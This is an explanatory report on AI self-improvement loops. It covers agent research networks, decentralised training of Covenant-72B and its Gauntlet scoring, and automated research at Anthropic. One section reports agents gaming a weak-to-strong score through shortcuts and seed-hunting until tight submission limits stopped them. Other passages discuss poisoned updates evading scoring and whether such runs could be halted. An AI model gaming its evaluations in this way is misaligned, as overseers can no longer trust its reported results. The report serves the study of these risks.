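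This is the "winner's curse", familiar from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a test set. They compared the scores with accuracy on 600 questions that the loop had never used. When the loop selected on 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposals were real improvements. The noise in this study came from short tests, while in autoresearch it comes from random variation in training. In both cases, keeping the best scores favors lucky results.

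Reusing the same validation text creates a separate problem. A user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set, because the agent would find settings that suit the quirks of that text. Repeating a run with a new seed can't detect this because the text is the same. Detecting it requires fresh text or a different kind of test, such as CORE, so the CORE result gives some reassurance about Karpathy's 20 changes.

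### How sharing spreads the error

If an agent working alone adopts a useless change, only that agent is affected, and other agents will make different mistakes. On a network where agents share their best results, the result with the luckiest score goes to the top of the ranking and the other agents start from it. Gao and colleagues call this "champion pollution", because every later comparison uses a baseline that is worse than its score suggests.

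As a result, useless or slightly harmful code accumulates in every agent's copy. The network also starts to reject good ideas. For example, a change with a true gain of 1*s* would beat an accurate baseline in 84% of single runs, but it would beat a baseline whose recorded score is 2.5*s* too good in only about 7%. Hu and Tang saw signs of this effect, which they call "lock-in", but could not establish how many real improvements their loops missed because of it.

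A false finding can look well supported because many agents have adopted it. Adoption by 23 agents would count as 23 confirmations if each agent tested the change against its own baseline and the network gave failures the same weight as successes. Hyperspace's gossip does carry individual results, but the leaderboard keeps only each peer's best, so a failed repeat does not appear in the ranking. False findings can therefore spread without any dishonesty, although deliberate cheating has spread through other agent networks.

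The Kaiming result is probably real. The 21% drop is very large compared with the variation Gao and colleagues measured, though they used H100s and laptops may be noisier. Human researchers had also established the technique long before. The smaller gains further down such a ranking are more doubtful.

### What replication would cost

The check that takes the least compute is to rerun the winning change once, which adds one run to the 100 already done. A useless change that looked 2.5*s* better will on average show no gain the second time. But one rerun is weak evidence, because a useless change still has an even chance of beating an accurate baseline.

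More certainty takes more runs. If an agent trains the old and new versions *n* times each, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). To be reasonably confident in a gain of size *d*, that error should be no more than half of *d*, which gives *n* = 8(*s*/*d*)². At five minutes per run, the cost on one GPU is:

| Size of gain | Runs of each version | Total runs | Training time |
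|---|---|---|---|
| 2*s* | 2 | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 1*s* | 8 | 16 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 0.5*s* | 32 | 64 | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Large gains take few repeat runs to confirm, but confirming a single gain of half *s* would take most of a night. A network could divide the repeats among its members and finish in minutes, provided the results were comparable. On Hyperspace, that would mean grouping machines by hardware.

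In AutoScientists, a team of agents works without a central planner. If a change appears to gain 2*s* or less, the agents rerun it with a second seed and adopt it only if both runs beat the current best. If it appears to gain more, they adopt it after one run. This threshold suits a single experiment better than a long search, because among 100 useless changes tested against an accurate baseline, there is a 90% chance that at least one appears to gain more than 2*s* and is adopted without a second run.

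Stricter rules may not make the search any faster. Hu and Tang tried several, including one that confirmed each winner on a separate half of the test set, and none reliably beat keeping the best score over a whole run. The clearer benefit is a more accurate measure of progress. When they scored the first and latest versions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection, their estimates of progress were no longer exaggerated on average, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

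### Later experiments with shared findings

Other developers have since built on the idea with autoresearch@home, an open project where any agent on the internet can read earlier experiments and add its own. Austin Baggio, who helped build it, describes it as "SETI@home, but for model training", after the project that used volunteers' computers to search radio signals for extraterrestrial life. His description includes no results.

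The better measurements come from teams of agents run by one operator. Starting from Karpathy's code, AutoScientists reached a loss of about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while a single autoresearch agent needed 65. After 50 experiments, the team's loss was 0.9777 and the single agent's was 0.9790, a gap slightly smaller than the 2*s* margin that Gao and colleagues use to rule out noise. The difference was clearer when both continued from the team's best version. The team accepted seven further improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. But the seven improvements lowered the loss by only 0.0047 in total, or about one *s* each, and one of them was a correction to the starting score.

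Gao and colleagues also tested whether sharing was responsible. Agents that could not see each other's results reached only 0.9833, well short of 0.9777. Agents that shared everything but could not change teams during the run also reached 0.9833 when the researchers had defined the teams in advance. They reached 0.9806 with teams they had formed themselves, and 0.9794 with the full system's own starting teams and hypotheses. Sharing therefore seems to help more when agents can organise themselves, and most when they can also reorganise as results come in. A team of two did as well as the usual nine, and a team of fourteen did worse, at 0.9821. Each figure comes from a single run, but they give little support to Hyperspace's slogan that more agents bring smarter breakthroughs.

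Meta researchers achieved a larger gain in *GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), which gave 20 agents running on GPT-6 Astra a shared code repository and 16 GPUs. Over 24 hours, the agents completed 1,465 successful five-minute experiments and cut the loss from 0.993 to 0.905. Part of this improvement reflects a bigger model, because size was not capped and the model being trained grew from 50 million weights to about 1.72 billion, mostly in a lookup table for short sequences of tokens.

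In another of their experiments, agents corrected a mistake by sharing their records. One agent had tested a promising design on 128 examples and rejected it. Other agents found the record, retested the design on 512 examples and reversed the verdict, and the design eventually won. Shah and colleagues later found that the 128-example test had ranked 5 of 12 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 1 of 12 for the longer test. A shared record can remove errors as well as spread them, if it includes failures and some agents recheck earlier results. Shah and colleagues still recommend human supervision and independent verification of anything such a system finds.

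### Small models, not the agents' own

In all of these projects, the agents improved a different model from the one they were running on. For example, an autoresearch agent that runs on Claude may train a model with 50 million weights. Improving that small model doesn't make Claude better at designing the next experiment, so the loop falls short of recursive self-improvement.

To close that gap, somebody would have to apply the findings to a frontier model, train it and use it as the next agent. Karpathy thinks this will happen and calls it "just engineering", though he concedes that it is far more complex at scale. His agent worked on 630 lines of code, and the code that trains a frontier model is orders of magnitude longer. The evidence that findings carry over to larger models comes from one project, which applied those from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one. The resulting model was on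 a par with one from 2019.

Hyperspace is even further away, because it has no shared model that incorporates its findings. Each node in the research loop trains its own small model and copies ideas from the other nodes without combining weights.

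## Covenant-72B: training one model over the open internet

A strong model needs far more compute than one volunteer on a network like Hyperspace has, so many volunteers would have to pool their machines to train a single model. Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, came from the largest training run of this kind with published figures. Unvetted contributors began training it over the internet in September 2025, and its developer, Covenant AI, described the finished model in March 2026. People designed and managed the run, so it tests only whether a decentralised network can supply enough compute, which is one precondition for self-improvement.

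### Why training normally needs fast links

At each training step, the software measures how well the model predicts a batch of text and calculates a small correction for every weight. Together, these corrections are called the gradient. To speed up training, developers put copies of the model on many chips, give each copy different text, and average the gradients so that the copies stay identical. The chips therefore have to exchange the whole gradient at every step.

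High-speed cables inside a data centre can carry that traffic, but home connections can't. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that a single exchange would take about eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second. The full training run, with about 235,000 exchanges, would take about 5,000 years.

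Machines can reduce the traffic by communicating less often or by sending less each time. With DiLoCo, a method from 2023, they communicate less often because each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps before combining its results with the others'. With SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, they also send less each time.

### SparseLoCo, one round at a time

A contributor, or peer, was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, because each peer held a full copy of the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe rounds that begin with the same weights, *θ*, on every peer and then go as follows:

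1. The peer trains its copy for 30 steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. This takes 20 minutes.
2. It subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference, Δ, sums up 30 steps of learning in one list of 72.7 billion numbers. At 32 bits each, the list takes up 291 gigabytes.
3. It compresses the list. It divides the numbers into blocks of 4,096 and keeps only the 64 largest in each block, ignoring their signs. Each survivor gets 2 bits for a rounded value and 12 bits for its position in the block.
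4. It uploads the compressed list, downloads the other peers' lists, averages them and subtracts the average from *θ*. Every peer does the same calculation, so they all start the next round with the same model.

The compression ratio follows from the third step. A block shrinks from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, and

131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

so 291 gigabytes become about 2. Because the peers also exchange updates only once in 30 steps, they send roughly 4,400 times less data than they would by sharing full gradients at every step.

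Throwing away 98% of the numbers would normally harm the model. In SparseLoCo, each peer limits the damage by saving what it did not send and adding 95% of it to the next round's difference. A small correction that repeats in the same direction therefore grows until it is large enough to send.

Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds a round on average, which left the chips training 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet, the figure was about 82%. But 70 seconds is too short for the connection speeds in the same paper, which gives limits of 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, 2 gigabytes take about 145 seconds to upload, and fetching the updates of 19 other peers takes about ten minutes. Perhaps the limits applied to each GPU, or the peers had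 faster connections. Either way, the method probably needs a faster connection than an ordinary household has.

*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced SparseLoCo and found that, despite the compression, the method reached a lower loss than DiLoCo, but only on models of up to 2 billion weights. Training in isolation also gets less efficient as more machines take part. Epoch AI cites a measurement that going from one machine to eight with DiLoCo was like losing a third of the compute, and extrapolates that 10,000 machines would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run.

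### How Gauntlet scores and pays contributors

Anyone could join the run without approval by registering on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for computing work in its own tokens, and sending updates. Some participants would have an incentive to send junk or copy someone else's work, and others might want to sabotage the model. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Gauntlet, the scoring system meant to prevent this. They first used it on a model with 1.2 billion weights.

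A participant called the validator applies a peer's update to the model and checks whether the model predicts text better. If *L*(*θ*, *D*) is the loss on a sample of text *D*, the peer's score is

*L*(*θ*, *D*) − *L*(*θ* − *β*Δ, *D*)

where *β* shrinks the update to reduce noise. A helpful update gets a positive score and a harmful one a negative score. The validator can test only a few peers each round, and scores from different rounds aren't comparable. It therefore ranks the peers that it tests together and adjusts a running rating for each, much as chess federations do for players.

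To catch copying, the validator assigns each peer its own portion of text. An honest update should improve prediction more on that portion than on other text, but a copied update should not. The validator keeps a running average of this comparison, which stays near zero for a copier, and multiplies it by the peer's rating, so a copier earns little even if the update it copied was excellent. Peers that upload late, use the wrong format or fall out of sync with the shared model lose a quarter of this average at each failed check.

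Each peer's payment is proportional to the square of the gap between its final score and the lowest score on the network. A peer with twice the gap of another earns four times as much, so the owner of ten GPUs earns more by running one strong peer than ten weak ones. The merge uses only the top-scoring peers, up to 20 a round for Covenant-72B, and gives them equal weight. It also scales down unusually large updates so that no single peer can dominate the average.

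Gauntlet measures how well the model predicts text but doesn't test how it behaves, so an update that slightly improved prediction while planting a hidden behaviour could score well. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss some malicious peers, and that one bad update can do damage before the sender's score falls.

### A model on a par with 2023

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × weights × tokens, because each token takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out the corrections. For Covenant-72B this gives

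6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The token count is an estimate. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, an early progress report on the run, explains that peers send only their updates, so nobody can count exactly how much text they processed.

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two others of similar size that developers had trained in data centres, and with two earlier models trained over the internet. The compute figures below use the same formula, and the scores are percentages of correct answers:

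| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Consilience (40B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in | Internet | Data centre | Data centre | Internet | Internet |
| Compute (10²³ FLOP) | 4.8 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
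| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |

Covenant-72B performs far better than the earlier internet models and about as well as the two data-centre models, though it used less compute than either. Consilience, which Nous Research trained on its Psyche network with approved contributors, did no better on MMLU than random guessing among four answers.

Covenant-72B took the lead on MMLU only after the final phase of training, which raised its score from 62.5, behind both data-centre models, to 67.1. That phase used about 1% of the tokens, but they were of higher quality and included instructions, code and mathematics. The lead therefore reflects the choice of data more than training over the internet. The rest of the table still suggests that SparseLoCo did not reduce quality much at this size. But Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and all five models are weak by the standards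 of 2026.

Accounts of the run correctly mention both "about 20 peers" and "more than 70 contributors". At most 20 peers' updates could count in one round, and the average was 16.9. An average of 24.4 peers were submitting updates at any time, so replacements were ready when someone dropped out. Over the whole run, at least 70 different network IDs contributed. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an ID can pass from one participant to another, but one participant could also have held several IDs.

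Even 20 peers have only about 160 chips in total. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, contrasts this with the tens to hundreds of thousands used for a modern frontier model. The run took 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each, or roughly 91 days. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, a report on a rival project, puts the price of a suitable server at about $50 an hour. At that rate, 17 peers for 91 days would cost a little under $2 million.

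### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B fits that estimate. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,040 times as much as Covenant-72B. Companies rarely disclose these figures, so the real gap may be wider. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* speculates that some 2026 models used 10²⁷ FLOP, which would double the gap.

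The compute behind decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in

log 1000 / log 4 ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which corresponds to a starting gap of about 2,000. Both estimates put the crossover around 2031.

Epoch AI doubts that this will happen, mainly because it would be hard to gather enough chips. It thinks developers could combine existing methods to train far larger models over the internet despite slow connections, with some loss of quality. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have delivered about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough for a model of GPT-4's generation but not for a frontier model today. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent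 on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and that the current growth could last another three to six years, though at the low end of that range they would never catch up.

There are plenty of chips in principle, since the largest data centres each hold less than 2% of the world's AI compute. But the chips' owners would have to contribute them, and the companies with the most chips can train more efficiently in their own data centres.

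The networks may also be starting from a lower speed than Epoch AI assumed. It put Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. But 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP over 91 days averages about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which would make the data centre roughly 5,000 times faster.

### Runs since Covenant-72B

At 20-fold annual growth, someone should train a decentralised model with about 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2027, a year after the Covenant-72B paper. The later runs with published figures are all smaller than Covenant-72B, but they address one of its weaknesses, the expensive server that each peer needs. Cruz objects that this requirement keeps almost everyone from joining, even if the rules let everyone in.

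Cruz's own project, Orion-100B, splits the model so that each machine holds only some of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next. A participant therefore needs only one older GPU, at about $1.25 an hour. The model had 100 billion weights, more than Covenant-72B, but trained for only two days on 1.1 billion tokens before the team stopped because of the cost. The run used about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B. It ran on 48 GPUs in five American data centres and was not open to outsiders.

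*Agora* (2026) describes a run that was open to the public and also split the model across machines. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer GPUs, worked with a few operator nodes to train a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. By the same formula, this took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, a nineteenth of Covenant-72B's total, even though far more machines took part.

0G, a blockchain company, advertises decentralised training at a larger scale, 107 billion weights, but presents this as a framework, not a finished model. An open project can also train a larger model without decentralising. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on GPUs donated by one foundation, with all its code and logs public. The model uses 23 billion of its weights for each token and was due to train on 18 trillion tokens, which implies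 about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or five times as much as Covenant-72B.

### Reinforcement learning needs less traffic

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes much of the compute, and scattered machines can do it well because they only have to send back text. They can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for the latest weights.

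Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 nodes generated attempts, and Epoch AI reports that this took four times as much compute as updating the weights. In Gensyn's RL Swarm, each participant trains its own model instead of sharing one, partly using answers from other participants. This makes RL Swarm closer to Hyperspace than to Covenant-72B.

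Prime Intellect was founded on decentralised training, but it went back to a centralised set-up for INTELLECT-3, a larger run that also used reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks INTELLECT-3's success prepares the way for larger decentralised runs. But the company's choice suggests that the convenience of a single site still matters a lot.

### Who could stop or change the run

Covenant-72B depended on several central points, although a decentralised network is supposed to have no single operator. The validator with the most tokens at stake named the peers whose updates would count and kept the saved copies of the model that newcomers loaded. Every update passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. In their paper on Gauntlet, Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could decentralise the validator's special duties, and they acknowledge that relying on a cloud provider is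 a weakness.

Nobody has published a test of deliberately halting such a run, but Covenant AI reported during the run that the validator had sometimes become unstable, for example by running out of memory, and that this could put peers out of sync with the shared model. Shutting down the validator or blocking the storage would therefore probably have stopped joint training, at least for a while. The peers could have restarted with another validator and other storage, since each had a full copy of the model. One peer training alone would have been about 17 times slower. Covenant AI has released the finished weights for anyone to download, so stopping the network now would not remove the model.

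People can also exert control through money. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. In *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), The Block reported that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, had accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off token payments to the company's projects and effectively controlling the three-person group that approves changes to the network. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments. He had sold some of his tokens in the projects, which reduced their payments as any sale would, and he said the projects weren't running at the time. He did not respond to the claim about the three-person group. Even on his account, a large investor can weaken a project by selling, because contributors who need $50 an hour for a server are unlikely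 to stay if the payments stop.

A small team also controlled the training recipe throughout, though nobody individually approved the 6,190 merged updates. When fewer peers took part than planned, the team held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule. When progress stalled late in the run, they reduced the size of each merged update by 35%. They also revised the reward rules, chose the data for the final phase, and turned the model into a chatbot in a last round of training outside the network.

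### Automatic replacement on the same network

Steeves rebuilt Covenant AI's part of the network within days of its departure, according to *Teutonic Is Live*, an enthusiastic article on TAO Daily, a site that covers Bittensor. In the new project, Teutonic, contributors download the current best model, improve it however they like and submit the result as a challenger, rather than having their updates merged. An automatic test then determines whether the challenger replaces the current best model, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the page that accompanies the released model.

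The test runs both models on the same passages and measures the difference in loss. It then resamples the results 10,000 times to estimate a lower bound on the true improvement, and the challenger wins only if that bound exceeds a fixed margin. At a significance level of 0.001, chance should explain at most about two wins in the 2,163 contests, but contributors replaced the model 203 times between June and August 2026. This test is much stricter than Hyperspace's ranking.

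The released model has 8.6 billion weights and scored 75.3 on MMLU, compared with 67.1 for Covenant-72B. But nobody has independently reproduced the scores, and the project has not said whether benchmark questions leaked into the training data. The model's total training compute is also unknown, because contributors chose their own hardware and training time. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, by greyAll, describes a planned successor with 110 billion weights, which were still at their random starting values when the page went up.

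Teutonic comes closer to a closed loop than Covenant-72B, because each replacement became the starting point for the next without needing a person's approval. The organisers still fixed the model's design and the winning margin, and they changed the mix of test data as the models improved. They also released the 191st winner as the best, although 12 later challengers had passed the test. Contributors could use AI agents to produce their challengers, but the page has no information on whether any did. It also has no record of safety training, and challengers competed only on how well they predicted text.

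## Anthropic and OpenAI: what people still do in the research loop

Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI help to build the successors of the models they run on, whereas the agents on Hyperspace tuned small models unrelated to their own. This case shows how far frontier developers have automated the research loop. It is not evidence about decentralised networks, because frontier developers do their research on machines they control.

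The research loop has six steps: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it, judging the results and approving what the company adopts. At Anthropic, AI now writes most of the code and can run a well-specified experiment by itself. People still set the direction and review much of the AI's work, but they are finding it harder to keep up with the reviewing.

### Choosing the question

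Junior staff at Anthropic get specific tasks, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced staff get a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and decide how to reach it. The most senior staff decide which problems are worth the effort. Anthropic reports that Claude can now work out how to reach a goal, but that choosing goals is still its weak point.

One employee said in spring 2026 that "humans have ideas" and that the models then implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. This speed has made it harder to choose which ideas to pursue, because staff now produce far more ideas and prototypes than the company can take on.

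Anthropic suggests that weak judgement might not limit AI for long, because breakthrough ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. But someone still has to decide which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce that judgement.

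The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation and estimated that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. His estimate, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), implies that people were still leading the research in late 2026.

### Designing the experiment

After someone has chosen the question, a researcher makes many smaller decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude on these decisions using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked on open-ended problems with Claude Code, its coding agent. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged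 whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

Over 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researchers had made mistakes, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than they do. Even a model with worse judgement could often improve on a step already known to be a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

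The two results allow a rough calculation. If a share *w* of a researcher's decisions are weak and the rest are strong, the model's overall win rate is

0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

which reaches 50% only when *w* is about 68%. The model would therefore come out ahead only if researchers made weak choices about two-thirds of the time. Real decisions don't divide so neatly, and the 20% figure covers several models, but a fair test would need moments picked at random.

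Hindsight is another problem, because the judge compared the known outcome of the researcher's choice with a suggestion from the model that nobody had carried out. This probably favored the model when the researcher's choice had turned out badly and the researcher when it had turned out well.

The test is better suited to comparing models, since all of them faced the same 129 moments. Even in that comparison, the rise from 51% to 64% is only about two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples. Claude has probably improved at these decisions, but by an uncertain amount.

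### Writing the code and running it

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code without accounting for their quality.

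On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two or three days.

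A session counts as a success if a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. If engineers trust the agent more and check its work less closely, they will make fewer corrections, and the success rate could rise without any improvement in the work.

Anthropic runs another test, which doesn't have this weakness, on every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how slow the starting code is, so real training runs won't speed up nearly as much. But the test shows that Claude is far better than people at improving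 a program against a fixed score.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are less reliable. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 people on Anthropic's research teams was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

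### Nine agents on an alignment problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents carried out most of a research project. The project was in alignment research, which studies how to make models behave as their developers intend. If AI becomes more capable than people, people will have to supervise systems whose work they can't fully judge. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and trains a stronger one.

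Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with about 0.5 billion weights as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. A student that copied its teacher exactly would also copy the teacher's mistakes, so the aim was to find a training method that brought out what the student could do beyond that. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

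PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher got 60% right and the ceiling was 80%, a student at 70% would have a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each had an isolated workspace, and they shared findings on a forum and code in a common store. The researchers removed the correct answers from the workspaces, so an agent had to send its predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, analysed the results and decided what to do next. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method reached 0.97. The effort cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

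The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 doesn't measure how much better the agents are at research. Two people working eight hours a day for a week work about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. The people were also tuning existing methods, while the agents started with the code for those methods and could request scores without limit.

Most of the agents' ideas were simple, but a few struck the researchers as "alien". One method scored each training example partly by how well the teacher's label fitted the way the student already grouped similar texts, then trained the student only on the better-scoring half. It reached a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful directions to fail. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that running many cheap experiments may make up for weaker research judgement, because an agent can try ideas that an experienced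 person would dismiss.

People mattered most before the agents started. They chose the models, the data, the score and the problem, which was unusually easy to automate because a single number measured success. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. When the researchers prescribed a detailed workflow, the agents did worse than when they planned their own work.

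### Where the agents' results broke down

The agents had developed their methods on chat data, so Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming:

| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Worse than the teacher alone |

The second method relied heavily on what the student could do before any training, and the student was much weaker at programming.

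The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The score rose by 0.5 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the production test apparently didn't include the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak, and they tried only one simple way of drawing it out. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the agents' best work would help a frontier model.

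The agents also gamed the score. On the mathematics data, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. On the programming data, where the task was to predict whether code was correct, one agent ran the code against tests and read off the answer. Another approach was to work out which AI model had written each solution and judge it by that model's track record. Agents also submitted repeatedly to find lucky random seeds, the same winner's curse problem that arises in autoresearch.

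Wen and colleagues found these tricks and disqualified the entries. Only a severe limit of around ten submissions over hundreds of hours stopped the gaming. Looser limits hardly helped, because the agents budgeted their attempts. Anthropic wrote elsewhere that setting the direction was people's only meaningful role in the project, but people also had to recognise that some high scores were worthless, and in a closed loop the next round would have built on those results.

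A follow-up in August produced better evidence of transfer. Anthropic had Claude agents train models to do better on public tests for deception, flattery and resistance to users who try to get round safety training. Anthropic (2026) found that the best method against deception also worked in a separate audit with longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times larger, though that model still had only 9 billion weights. On average, the agents' best ideas closed more of the gap to a perfect safety score than ideas from experienced researchers.

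### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Results from single tasks don't show whether a company's models are improving faster overall. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure that directly. Between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

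The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent rate relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
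| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The 95% interval covers random variation within a single method, while the second row shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of method. At the low end of that row, there is hardly any acceleration. Adding other developers lowers the estimate, which METR thinks may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR's overall estimate is about twice the earlier rate, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

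Anthropic's Mythos models were a large step up, and a single jump can look like faster growth if someone fits a straight line through it. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could support a single jump as the explanation, but that METR's data on unreleased models count against it. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. That would still be a lasting acceleration, but a smaller one.

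The index also measures only part of what models do. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", and many of the benchmarks are close to saturation, which makes further gains harder to measure. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so developers can train models on them. Models may not have improved at the same rate in work such as choosing a research question.

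### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

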